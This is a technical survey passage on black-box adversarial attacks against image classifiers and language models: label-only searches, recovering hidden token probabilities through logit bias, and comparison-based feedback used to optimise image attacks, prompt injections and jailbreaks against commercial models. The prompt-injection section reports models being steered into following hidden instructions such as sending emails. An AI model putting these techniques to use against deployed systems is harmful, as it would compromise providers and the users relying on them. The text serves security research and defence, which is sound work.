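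Most of the extra queries an attacker needs in practice when given only labels come from having to find the boundary and stay there. Losing the weights can't explain so large a difference. With scores, an attacker can measure progress anywhere, including at the original image, and can stop at the first error within the bound. An attacker with only labels has to start with a large change and reduce it from one boundary point to the next. HopSkipJump uses $100\sqrt{t}$ copies in iteration $t$, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five iterations and 20,000 for a little over 40.

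### Searching for the direction with the nearest boundary

OPT, the attack by Cheng and colleagues, searches over directions instead of images. For each direction $\theta$ from the original image $x$, it considers the distance to the nearest error:

$$r(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : C\!\left(x + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq y\right\}$$

Here $C$ is the label the model returns and $y$ is the correct class. A targeted attacker replaces the condition with $C = t$. The distance usually changes smoothly as the direction turns, even though the label doesn't, so the attacker can use the distance as a score. The attack estimates the gradient of $r$ from 20 random directions per step, much as NES does with scores. Cheng and colleagues proved that if $r$ is smooth, the number of steps needed to reach a nearly flat point grows at most in proportion to $d$.

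Because the method needs no gradients, it also works on models that have none. Against gradient-boosted decision trees trained on handwritten digits, the attack needed about 32,000 queries to find adversarial examples at an average $L_2$ distance of 0.55.

OPT uses many queries because it needs a binary search for every value of $r$. Sign-OPT, a later attack, replaces most of these searches with one query each. It turns the direction slightly and queries the point at the old distance. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is closer in the new direction, and otherwise it is further away. The response gives only the sign of the change in $r$, so Sign-OPT again needs about 1.57 times as many directions as it would with exact differences. It needs the distances only to choose how far to step.

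RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) is designed for $L_\infty$ bounds and considers only directions in which every pixel value goes up or down by the same amount. It flips the signs in one block of values at a time, keeps the flip if the boundary is now closer, and moves on to smaller blocks, much like SignHunter. It doesn't estimate a gradient, but it still measures distances by binary search, which takes about 10 queries for a precision of 0.001.

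Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBA* that the attacker only has to know which of two directions is better. Their attack queries both at the same distance. If the model misclassifies only one of the two images, that direction has the closer boundary. If it misclassifies both or neither, the attacker changes the distance and tries again. At the median of the likely boundary distances, each direction has an even chance of causing an error. If the two are independent, half of the attempts separate them, so a comparison takes four queries on average, two per attempt. In tests on six networks, the version that estimates this median, ADBA-md, needed 3.4 to 3.9 queries per iteration.

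Wang and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with an untargeted goal, an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. These are their results for ResNet-50, with means and medians over successful attacks only:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9.2% | 2,097 | 1,387 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 | 1,727 |
| HopSkipJump | 12.7% | 1,220 | 401 |
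| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 721 |
| ADBA | 97.9% | 769 | 339 |
| ADBA-md | 99.3% | 686 | 273 |

The result for HopSkipJump is hard to reconcile with its inventors' test. Chen and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with the same goal and measured a median $L_\infty$ change of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so the attack must have come within 0.05 on more than half of the images. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues used only 100 images and older weights for the network, or because Wang and colleagues ran the version of HopSkipJump that minimises $L_2$ distance. Either way, the table probably overstates RayS's lead. The comparison between RayS and ADBA is more reliable because both attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

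In December 2025, Xu and colleagues added momentum to ray search. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a second direction that accumulates earlier progress. At each step it does the following:

1. Mix the current direction with the accumulated one to get a point further ahead.
2. Estimate the gradient of $r$ there from signs, as Sign-OPT does, and measure the actual slope along the estimated direction.
3. Use this slope to update both directions. For the accumulated one, first scale up the estimate to correct for the small share of the gradient that a few signs capture on average.

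If $r$ is smooth and convex, the proven upper bound on the remaining error for an idealised version of the attack is proportional to $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. Nobody has shown that $r$ is convex for real image classifiers, so support for the attack there comes from experiments. A second version, PARS-OPT, also uses gradient directions from surrogate models.

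### How far query counts have fallen

Cheng and colleagues ran an untargeted Boundary Attack against ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images. The average $L_2$ change was 5.98 after 123,407 queries. OPT reached 4.71 after 127,086 queries, so the first improvement on ImageNet was modest.

HopSkipJump brought a larger one. Chen and colleagues also used ResNet-50 and 100 ImageNet images, and report these median $L_2$ changes for untargeted attacks:

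| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump found adversarial examples closer to the original inputs with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. OPT's examples were closer than the Boundary Attack's at 5,000 queries but farther away at 20,000.

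Two papers tested later attacks on the same network, Inception-v4, with 1,000 ImageNet images of 299 by 299 pixels. They are *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) and a paper by Xu and colleagues. The table gives the mean $L_2$ change that remained after each budget, so smaller values mean a better attack.

| Attack | Tested by | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
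|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Ma and colleagues | 66.3 | 75.5 | — |
| HopSkipJump | Ma and colleagues | 8.9 | 31.0 | — |
| HopSkipJump | Xu and colleagues | 11.7 | 33.0 | 19.5 |
| Sign-OPT | Ma and colleagues | 9.3 | 30.0 | — |
| Sign-OPT | Xu and colleagues | 8.8 | 27.5 | 16.3 |
| QEBA | Xu and colleagues | 3.7 | 18.0 | 9.3 |
| ARS-OPT | Xu and colleagues | 9.3 | 24.0 | 12.7 |
| ARS-OPT, smaller search space | Xu and colleagues | 3.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
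| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | Xu and colleagues | 3.1 | 17.2 | 12.3 |

The two papers' results for HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT differ by up to about 30%, so only larger gaps between one paper's rows and the other's are meaningful. The gap between the Boundary Attack and all the attacks after it is far larger.

Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the $L_2$ change is below $\sqrt{0.001d}$, which is 16.4 for these images. In untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump needed between 6,000 and 8,000 queries to bring the mean change below 16.4. Sign-OPT and ARS-OPT needed between 4,000 and 6,000, ARS-OPT with a smaller search space needed between 2,000 and 4,000, and PARS-OPT with two surrogates needed at most 2,000. The Boundary Attack's mean change was still far above 16.4 after 10,000 queries.

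Momentum did little for untargeted attacks on this network. Plain ARS-OPT was slightly behind Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries on. Drawing random directions from a smaller space of 56 by 56 pixels helped much more. QEBA, a 2020 variant of HopSkipJump that also reduces the search space, did slightly better still. Momentum was more useful in targeted attacks and against a newer network, Swin Transformer. In untargeted attacks on Swin Transformer with 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT reduced the mean change to 7.2, compared with 9.9 for Sign-OPT. Against CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, ARS-OPT succeeded in 31% of untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries, compared with 19% for Sign-OPT.

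A fair comparison of label-only and score-based attacks needs the same goal, bound, query budget and network. ADBA-md, which uses labels, and Square Attack, which uses scores, nearly meet these conditions on Inception v3. Both ran untargeted attacks with an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, and both succeeded on 99.7% of images. Square Attack needed 197 queries on average, with a median of 24, while ADBA-md needed 418, with a median of 149. The label-only attack therefore needed about twice as many queries on average and six times as many at the median. The two attacks make similar changes, since both shift blocks of pixel values up or down by an equal amount. But different researchers ran them on different images, so these ratios are rough. On ResNet-50, the ratio of the averages was about nine, though Wang and colleagues used newer weights for that network.

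An attacker with gradients can still get closer to the original image than one who sees only labels. On the 100 ImageNet images that Cheng and colleagues used, Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack needed an average $L_2$ change of 1.94, while OPT still needed 3.11 after 237,342 queries. Chen and colleagues report that untargeted HopSkipJump matched gradient attacks on ImageNet with 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but the gradient attacks in that comparison were targeted, which is harder. On CIFAR-10, where both kinds of attack were targeted, HopSkipJump came about as close as the gradient attacks after 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

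### What weakens label-only attacks

If each label is independently wrong with probability $p$, wrong labels cancel some of the right ones, and the signal in HopSkipJump's gradient estimate shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2p$. To reach the same accuracy, the attacker needs $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many perturbed copies, which is about 1.6 times for $p = 0.1$ and 4 times for $p = 0.25$.

Binary search is more fragile. After one wrong label, the attacker discards the half of the line that contains the crossing, and later queries can't recover it. With $p = 0.05$, all 26 labels in a search are right only about 26% of the time. Repeating each query and taking the majority label helps if the errors vary between repeats. Small random shifts in the scores rarely change labels far from the boundary, but these attacks send most of their queries very close to it.

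**Uneven boundaries.** The calculation with signs assumed a flat boundary, and Chen and colleagues show that HopSkipJump's estimate can become less accurate as the gradient varies more from point to point. Ma and colleagues used the same assumption to improve the attack. Their version steps to the point where a line from the original image just touches a hemisphere around the current boundary point. They prove that, if the boundary is flat, this step gives the next crossing closest to the original image. After 10,000 queries against Inception-v3, their version reduced the mean change from 30.4 to 25.6 in targeted attacks, but only from 8.0 to 7.8 in untargeted attacks.

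If the boundary curves the wrong way, the line can meet it at a worse point. Ma and colleagues replaced the hemisphere with a narrower shape for such cases. This version did better against adversarially trained models, whose boundaries tend to be more curved. Ray search has a related problem. If a small turn takes the ray past the edge of a region of errors, $r$ jumps, and its local slope does not predict the jump.

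**Small budgets.** Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, allowed only 1,000 queries per image. The following success rates are for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet images:

| Attack | $L_2$ bound of 10 | $L_2$ bound of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 15.4% | 27.0% |
| OPT | 15.8% | 32.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 14.8% | 28.4% |
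| Sign-OPT | 24.7% | 43.5% |
| Bayes attack | 37.2% | 66.7% |

HopSkipJump was no better than the Boundary Attack here, which is plausible because the budget allowed only five iterations. But the paper that introduced HopSkipJump reports a median change of 9.75 with the same budget and network architecture, which would mean a success rate of over 50% at a bound of 10. Results at small budgets evidently depend a lot on the images and the setup.

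Shukla and colleagues' Bayes attack needed only 55 queries on average for its successes at the larger bound. It hardly uses feedback, because the search stops at the model's first error and every response before that is the same. The attacker uses these failures only to avoid trying similar changes. Most of the attack's advantage comes from restricting the search to smooth, low-frequency patterns. When it used random patterns instead, its success rate at the larger bound fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

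A targeted attack must move an image into one particular wrong class, and few directions lead there, although any large enough change usually takes the image out of its correct class. Ma and colleagues give this as the reason RayS works only for untargeted attacks. HopSkipJump can start from an image of the target class, but that image may be very different from the original, and Chen and colleagues warn that the search may get stuck at a poor solution. In their ImageNet test, the median $L_2$ change after 20,000 queries was 0.84 for untargeted attacks and 10.95 for targeted ones. The targeted attack's median $L_\infty$ change by then was 0.091, still larger than the 0.05 that the label attack of Ilyas and colleagues achieved on another network with a median of 2.7 million queries.

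## Language models that return token probabilities or only text

A language model is also a classifier, with each token in its vocabulary as a class. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. To generate a token, the model uses the text so far to compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, the service picks a token, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. Some services return these probabilities and others return only the text. An attacker can get a score from either, although getting one from text alone takes more work.

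### Logprobs as a score

The logprob of token $i$ is the natural logarithm of its probability:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$. The sum is the same for every token, so the difference between two logprobs equals the difference between the two logits.

Suppose an attacker wants to stop a model that accepts images from detecting the dog in a photograph. The attacker asks the model whether the image contains a dog and tells it to reply with 1 or 0. The margin is the logprob of "1" minus the logprob of "0" at the first token of the reply, and an attack written for a score oracle can use it directly.

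Logarithms also make early progress easier to see. In the earlier rounding example, lowering the margin by 0.1 changes a probability from 0.99 to 0.98896, which still rounds to 0.99. The logprob of the other answer rises from -4.61 to -4.51, so the change is visible at two decimals.

Logprobs are probably less useful on a model that reasons at length before it answers. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes "1", so the probability of that token may be close to 100% even if the model would have reached the other answer on another run. The attacker would learn more from how often the reasoning ends in "1", but estimating that takes repeated requests.

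### What the main providers return in 2026

OpenAI's chat interface can act as a top-k oracle. Developers can request the logprob of each token in the reply, and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, according to the interface's reference page, *Create chat completion*. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings from any request that uses reasoning. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore return only text.

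Switching reasoning off doesn't guarantee logprobs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports errors when requesting them from GPT-5.2 without reasoning. According to a reply, models in the GPT-5.4 series returned the chosen token's logprob but an empty list of alternatives. (For a question with two possible answers, the chosen token's logprob is nearly enough, since the other answer has most of the remaining probability.) Birur and colleagues got only letters from GPT-6 Luna's chat interface.

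Google added logprobs to its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Google Cloud's reference documentation describes one setting that turns them on and another that sets the number of alternatives. But developers on Google's forum report that newer models don't support them. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describes requests to previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro that had worked but suddenly began returning an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reports getting logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from either newer model. A third post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google's newer interface leaves out both settings. These reports come from users and are not a stated Google policy.

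Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) say in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* that Anthropic's Claude models return no logprobs. They cite Anthropic as an example of a provider that deliberately limits what its interface exposes.

Providers may withhold token probabilities for reasons other than security. For requests with reasoning, OpenAI also removes the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the service picks tokens, so this rule may have more to do with how reasoning models run.

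### Finding a hidden probability with logit bias

The logit bias setting lets a user add a number to any token's logit before the softmax. A developer might use it to ban a word or restrict the model to a fixed set of answers. OpenAI's reference gives the allowed range as -100 to 100. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the same setting can reveal the probabilities of tokens outside the returned list.

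Suppose a service returns the five likeliest tokens and the attacker's target token $i$ isn't one of them. Let $R$ be the likeliest token. The attacker adds a bias $B$ to the target, large enough to bring it into the top five, and the service returns these two logprobs among others:

$$y_i^B = z_i + B - \log N \qquad y_R^B = z_R - \log N$$

Here $N$ is the new sum of exponentials. The attacker doesn't know $N$, but it cancels when they subtract one logprob from the other, which leaves

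$$z_R - z_i = y_R^B - y_i^B + B$$

(Carlini and colleagues print the last term with a minus sign, but their own definitions give a plus.)

For example, suppose that without bias, $R$ has a logprob of -0.01 and the target's logit is 12 lower. With a bias of 15 on the target, the service returns about -0.049 for the target and -3.049 for $R$. The attacker recovers the logit gap by computing -3.049 + 0.049 + 15 = 12. The target's logprob without the bias is therefore -12.01, a probability of about 6 in a million. An attacker who could only read sampled replies would see this token about once in 164,000 tries.

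An attacker who tracks only one token can leave the bias on throughout the attack. Every response then includes that token's logit relative to $R$, so the attack takes no more queries than it would with a full list of scores. Recovering the logits of the whole vocabulary takes more queries, because each response can include only four new tokens alongside $R$.

Stricter limits make the method slower or less precise. If the service returns only the top token's logprob and allows only a bias of 0 or -1, the attacker can lower the target's logit by 1 and watch the top token become slightly more likely. With $y$ and $y'$ as the top token's logprob before and after, the target's probability is

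$$p_i = \frac{1 - e^{\,y - y'}}{1 - 1/e}$$

A target with a probability of 0.01 raises the top logprob by 0.0063. A target with a probability of 0.000006 raises it by only 0.0000038, so rounding or small numerical errors can easily hide that increase.

The attacker doesn't need logprobs if the service always picks the most likely token. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a binary search for the smallest bias that, when added to the target token's logit, makes the service choose that token. This bias equals the gap between the target's original logit and the top token's. If the gap is between 0 and 20, ten queries find it to within 0.02. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that an attacker who also has the top token's logprob can subtract the bias from it to get the target's logprob.

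Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries each method needs for each logit, and how many bits of the result agree with the true value:

| What the service returns | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Comparison with a reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top logprob, bias of 0 or -1 | Change in the top token's logprob | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
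| Chosen token only | Search over many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The last two rows are surprising because a service that returns only the most likely token is a label oracle, and labels alone can't distinguish a model from another whose logits are all twice as large. Logit bias makes the two distinguishable, because closing the gap between two tokens' logits takes twice as much bias in the second model. This input setting therefore strengthens the oracle even though the service still returns only a token.

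The method was developed for a different purpose than adversarial examples.

Carlini and colleagues wanted full lists of logits to reconstruct a model's last layer, and they reconstructed that layer for OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under \$20. They told the providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

They suggest defences such as removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, or rejecting requests that combine logit bias with logprobs, which would make their attack about ten times as expensive. They also consider capping the number of biased queries for each prompt. That could stop someone who needs thousands of logits for one prompt, but an attacker searching for an adversarial example changes the prompt at every step and needs only one biased query each time.

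OpenAI's reference page still lists both logprobs and logit bias. It doesn't specify whether the returned logprobs include the bias, and the algebra above works only if they do.

### Choosing the question as well as the input

An attacker who receives only text from a chat model has no logprobs, but can often choose what to ask about each input, including how the attack is progressing. An image classifier doesn't allow this because it performs the same classification task on every input.

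The attack by Zhang and colleagues does this by asking for comparisons. It works as follows for the photograph of the dog:

1. Make a small random change to the current image.
2. Send the model both versions and ask which is less likely to contain a dog.
3. If the model picks the new version, keep it. Otherwise, keep the old one.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, and test the result by asking whether the image contains a dog.

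The model's answer in the second step is a single bit that, if correct, shows whether the margin has fallen. Square Attack needs no other feedback, so Zhang and colleagues used its random changes and replaced its score comparison with the model's answer.

This requires the attacker to be able to ask the same model their own question, which a finished application may not allow. For example, a photo-sharing site might screen uploads with a language model but show users only "accepted" or "rejected". Someone who uploads two versions of a photo can't ask which came closer to being accepted.

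If the attacker knows which model the site uses and can rent access to it from the provider, they can prepare the image using that access and upload only the result to the site. This is a transfer attack with an unusually good surrogate. It can still fail if the site resizes images, adds its own instructions or runs another version of the model. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker can send the target model any prompt, so their success rates don't account for these failures.

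### Stated confidence and comparisons

Asking the model how confident it is would be simpler than asking for comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, whose weights are public, so that they could check its answers against its logits. They ran Square Attack with the true logits as feedback and, at each step, asked the model to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was that the image contained a dog. Almost all its answers were 0, 5 or 95. If the rating stays at 95 through hundreds of small improvements, it helps the search no more than a label would.

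Comparisons tracked the logits much better. When the model wrongly chose the new image, the two logits were close, so accepting the change set the search back only slightly. More often, the model rejected a change that would have helped, which slows the search but doesn't undo earlier progress. If the model accepted only half of the helpful changes, the search would need roughly twice as many queries to make the same number of them.

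Zhang and colleagues also found that closed models generally accepted changes more often, but don't report how many of those changes were improvements.

### Fooling models about images

Zhang and colleagues used 57 ImageNet photographs in their main experiment, all of which every model recognised before the attack. The budget was 1,000 queries and the $L_\infty$ bound was 32/255, about two and a half times the 0.05 used in many of the classifier experiments. An untargeted attack succeeded if the model answered "no" when asked whether the image contained the original object.

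They ran one version of the attack using comparisons and, on models that returned logprobs, a second version using those instead. They also ran both versions from a better starting point, an adversarial example prepared on three CLIP models. The table gives the success rates, in which each image accounts for about 1.75 percentage points.

| Model | Comparisons | Logprobs | Transfer alone | Transfer, then comparisons | Transfer, then logprobs |
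|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 92.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 45.6% | 57.9% | 71.9% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | — | 71.9% | 80.7% | — |
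| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | — | 35.1% | 59.6% | — |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | — | 49.1% | 56.1% | — |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | — | 31.6% | 64.9% | — |

Logprobs gave the attacker a large advantage on five of the six models that returned them. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama-3.2-11B and GPT-4o mini, the attack using comparisons succeeded on a little under 60% as many images as the attack using logprobs. On the smallest Qwen model, the attack using comparisons succeeded on only 3 images, while the attack using logprobs succeeded on 53. That model always picked the first image in each comparison, even after Zhang and colleagues swapped the two, so its answers gave the attacker no feedback.

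On Llama-3.2-90B, the comparison attack succeeded on 16 images and the logprob attack on 6 (10.5%). If the two attacks were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. But an attacker who receives logprobs also receives the text and could run the comparison attack, so the lower success rate must reflect a weakness in this logprob attack. When both attacks started from transferred examples, the logprob attack did better, at 80.7% compared with 70.2%, so its earlier search may have become stuck near the original image.

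These rates don't isolate the effect of feedback. The models recognised all of the unchanged images, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many they would have missed after the same number of random changes, accepted regardless of the models' answers. The three successes on the smallest Qwen model suggest that chance achieves little there, though a search that never accepts a change can't build on earlier changes. The bound was also loose enough to allow visible changes. In one published log, the model explained its choice by noting that a purple square covered the part of the image that showed the fish.

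Transferred examples, which needed no feedback from the target, fooled GPT-4o mini on 92.9% of images, and adding comparisons fooled it on only one more. Zhang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models process images with a component much like CLIP. Comparisons helped most where transfer was weak. On Claude Opus 4, transfer alone succeeded on 31.6% of images and comparisons alone on 26.3%. Using both raised success to 64.9%, a large gain from feedback that the provider had never meant to offer.

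Targeted attacks succeeded only if the model reported a specific wrong object and no longer reported the right one. Attacks using comparisons failed completely on the Qwen and Llama models, which apparently couldn't judge such a two-part question, although attacks using logprobs succeeded on them. Among the stronger models, GPT-5 mini showed the largest gain, from 70.1% to 79.0%, or about five images.

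### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides an instruction in material that a model processes for someone else, such as a document it is summarising. Zhang and colleagues adapted 56 test cases from AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents. The user asked for a summary, a translation, or a review of code or a résumé, and the attack succeeded if the model followed the hidden instruction, for example by sending an email. The attacker changed a string of tokens after the instruction and used either logprobs or comparisons to decide which changes to keep.

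| Model | Before the search | With logprobs | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | — | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | — | 62.5% |

Logprobs and comparisons performed similarly here. Their results differed by one test case on each GPT-4o model, and comparisons did better on Llama-3.1-70B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing a model directly towards a compliant reply can trigger its defences, while a request for a comparison seems harmless. It may also matter that a logprob describes only one token. In the image test that token was the whole answer, but here the probability of a particular opening word only indirectly measures whether the model will go on to send an email.

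The rates aren't comparable across models. Zhang and colleagues added protective instructions to GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5, which would otherwise have been too easy to attack, and varied the wording of the hidden instructions by model and task.

Comparisons also guided jailbreak attacks, which try to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. These attacks had high success rates on most of the models tested, but GPT-4o mini refused to make the comparisons.

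### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to comparison-based attacks because they are better at comparing inputs. The best evidence comes from the Qwen family, where the comparison-based attack fooled the 3B, 7B and 72B models on 3, 12 and 27 of the 57 images, respectively. The attack with logprobs did slightly worse on the 72B model than on the two smaller ones, so the larger models were not easier to fool in general. Better feedback is therefore a plausible explanation for the rise.

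The other families don't show the same pattern. The results for the two Llama models differed by one image. Claude Haiku 3.5, the smallest of the three Claude models tested, was the easiest to fool, at 45.6%, compared with 26.3% for Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 mini was harder to fool than the older GPT-4o mini. The margin of error is also wide with 57 images, so a measured rate of 47.4% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 60%.

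A model's success rate in this test depends on its ability to compare images, how far an image must change before the model misses the object, how the model processes images, and how readily it prefers the new version. The last three differ between providers and between generations, so comparing GPT-5 mini with Claude Opus 4 provides little evidence about the effect of capability. Comparisons within the Qwen family are also limited because they include only three models.

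The results better support a narrower claim, that a model needs some minimum ability to compare inputs before its answers can guide this attack. The smallest Qwen model lacked that ability, and most of the others had it. It is still unknown whether the risk keeps growing beyond that point. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. A direct test would give models of different sizes the same pairs of images and check each model's choices against its own logits, as Zhang and colleagues did for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

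## The case for withholding scores, premise by premise

A provider that returns only a label or text can defend this choice as a security measure. The argument rests on five premises:

1. Attackers need scores to find adversarial examples.
2. The service is the attacker's only source of feedback.
3. Attackers can't rebuild the withheld scores from what the service returns.
4. The extra queries cost too much, or the provider notices them.
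5. Honest users lose little without scores.

The conclusion could mean either that attacks take more work or that the model becomes robust. People often mistakenly treat evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second.

### Do attackers need scores?

Attackers who can see scores usually need fewer queries. On Inception v3, for example, the label-only attack ADBA-md took about twice as many queries on average as Square Attack, which uses scores.

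But attackers don't strictly need scores, because label-only attacks also work. A defender can reply that the extra queries these attacks need still matter, above all when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. That weaker premise is well supported, but the argument then depends on the price of queries and on whether the attacker can get feedback elsewhere.

### Is the service the only source of feedback?

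A surrogate model gives the attacker gradients and full scores, but these may be wrong for the target. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared five ImageNet networks and found that their gradients for the same image were almost at right angles. Targeted examples made on one network received the intended label from another at most 4% of the time. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and data.

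*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) provides similar evidence for language models, using attacks from a public competition. Of the injections that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker whose only surrogate was a model like Qwen3 VL 235B would depend heavily on the target's own responses. However, injections that worked on robust models also worked on many other models, so the choice of surrogate matters a great deal.

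Attackers can train a surrogate on the target's labels, use public models as surrogates to prepare examples without querying the target, or combine a surrogate with queries.

### Training a surrogate from labels

Papernot and colleagues showed in 2017 that an attacker can use labels to build a model that supplies the missing gradients. Their method works as follows for a service that recognises handwritten digits:

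1. Collect a small set of images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Ask the service to label them.
3. Train a surrogate on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel value a fixed distance in the direction that raises the surrogate's probability for the label the service gave.
5. Add the new images to the set and go back to the second step.

If $S_\rho$ is the set of images after $\rho$ rounds, the fourth and fifth steps give

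$$S_{\rho+1} = \left\{x + \lambda\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla F_{O(x)}(x)\right) : x \in S_\rho\right\} \cup S_\rho$$

where $O(x)$ is the label from the service, $F_{O(x)}$ is the surrogate's probability for that label, and $\lambda$ is the distance, usually 0.1. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, which makes their labels more informative about the target's decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues also tried random noise images, but surrogates trained on these learned nothing useful.

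They tested the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on their MNIST digits and returned only labels. A surrogate that started from 150 MNIST digits reached 81.2% accuracy. They used it to alter 10,000 test images with a single gradient step of 0.3, and MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. A surrogate that started from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad was only 67.0% accurate, but MetaMind still misclassified 78.72% of its altered images.

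The surrogate therefore doesn't need to be a good classifier, as long as its decision boundary lies close to the target's in the places the attack uses. On a traffic-sign task with 43 classes, examples from a surrogate with 60.1% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from surrogates with 71.4% accuracy.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services. They queried each classifier for 800 labels and used the labels to train a surrogate with logistic regression, a very simple kind of classifier. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples made with its surrogate, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but the researchers didn't use them.

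The attacker makes the 800 queries only once. Spread over the 10,000 test images, they come to 0.08 queries per image, plus one to submit the result. Attacks such as HopSkipJump need a new set of queries for every image.

These results come from easy conditions, though. The images had only 784 pixels, any wrong digit counted as a success, and the bound of 0.3 was six times the 0.05 common in ImageNet experiments. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) reports that training surrogates from queries had so far worked only for very small datasets. A defender of the premise could therefore argue that the method is impractical against a large photograph classifier, but an attacker can download a surrogate for photographs instead of training one.

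### Transfer without any queries

In a pure transfer attack, the attacker prepares the adversarial example without using the target's responses. Sometimes the attacker has no alternative. The 2023 survey by Suya and colleagues describes the case of someone who sends malware to a victim but can't query the victim's malware filter.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* suggests why such attacks work even though different networks' gradients hardly agree. In a two-dimensional slice around one example image, the networks' boundaries between the correct class and all others lined up closely, so a large enough step could leave the correct region for every network at once. The regions for particular wrong classes matched less well, which would explain why targeted attacks transferred so rarely.

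The remedy was to attack several networks together. The attacker maximises the average probability that the surrogates assign to the target class, while penalising large changes to the input. When targeted examples were prepared on four networks, the fifth assigned them the intended label 11% to 46% of the time, depending on which network was left out. Untargeted examples prepared the same way reduced the fifth network's accuracy to 6% or less.

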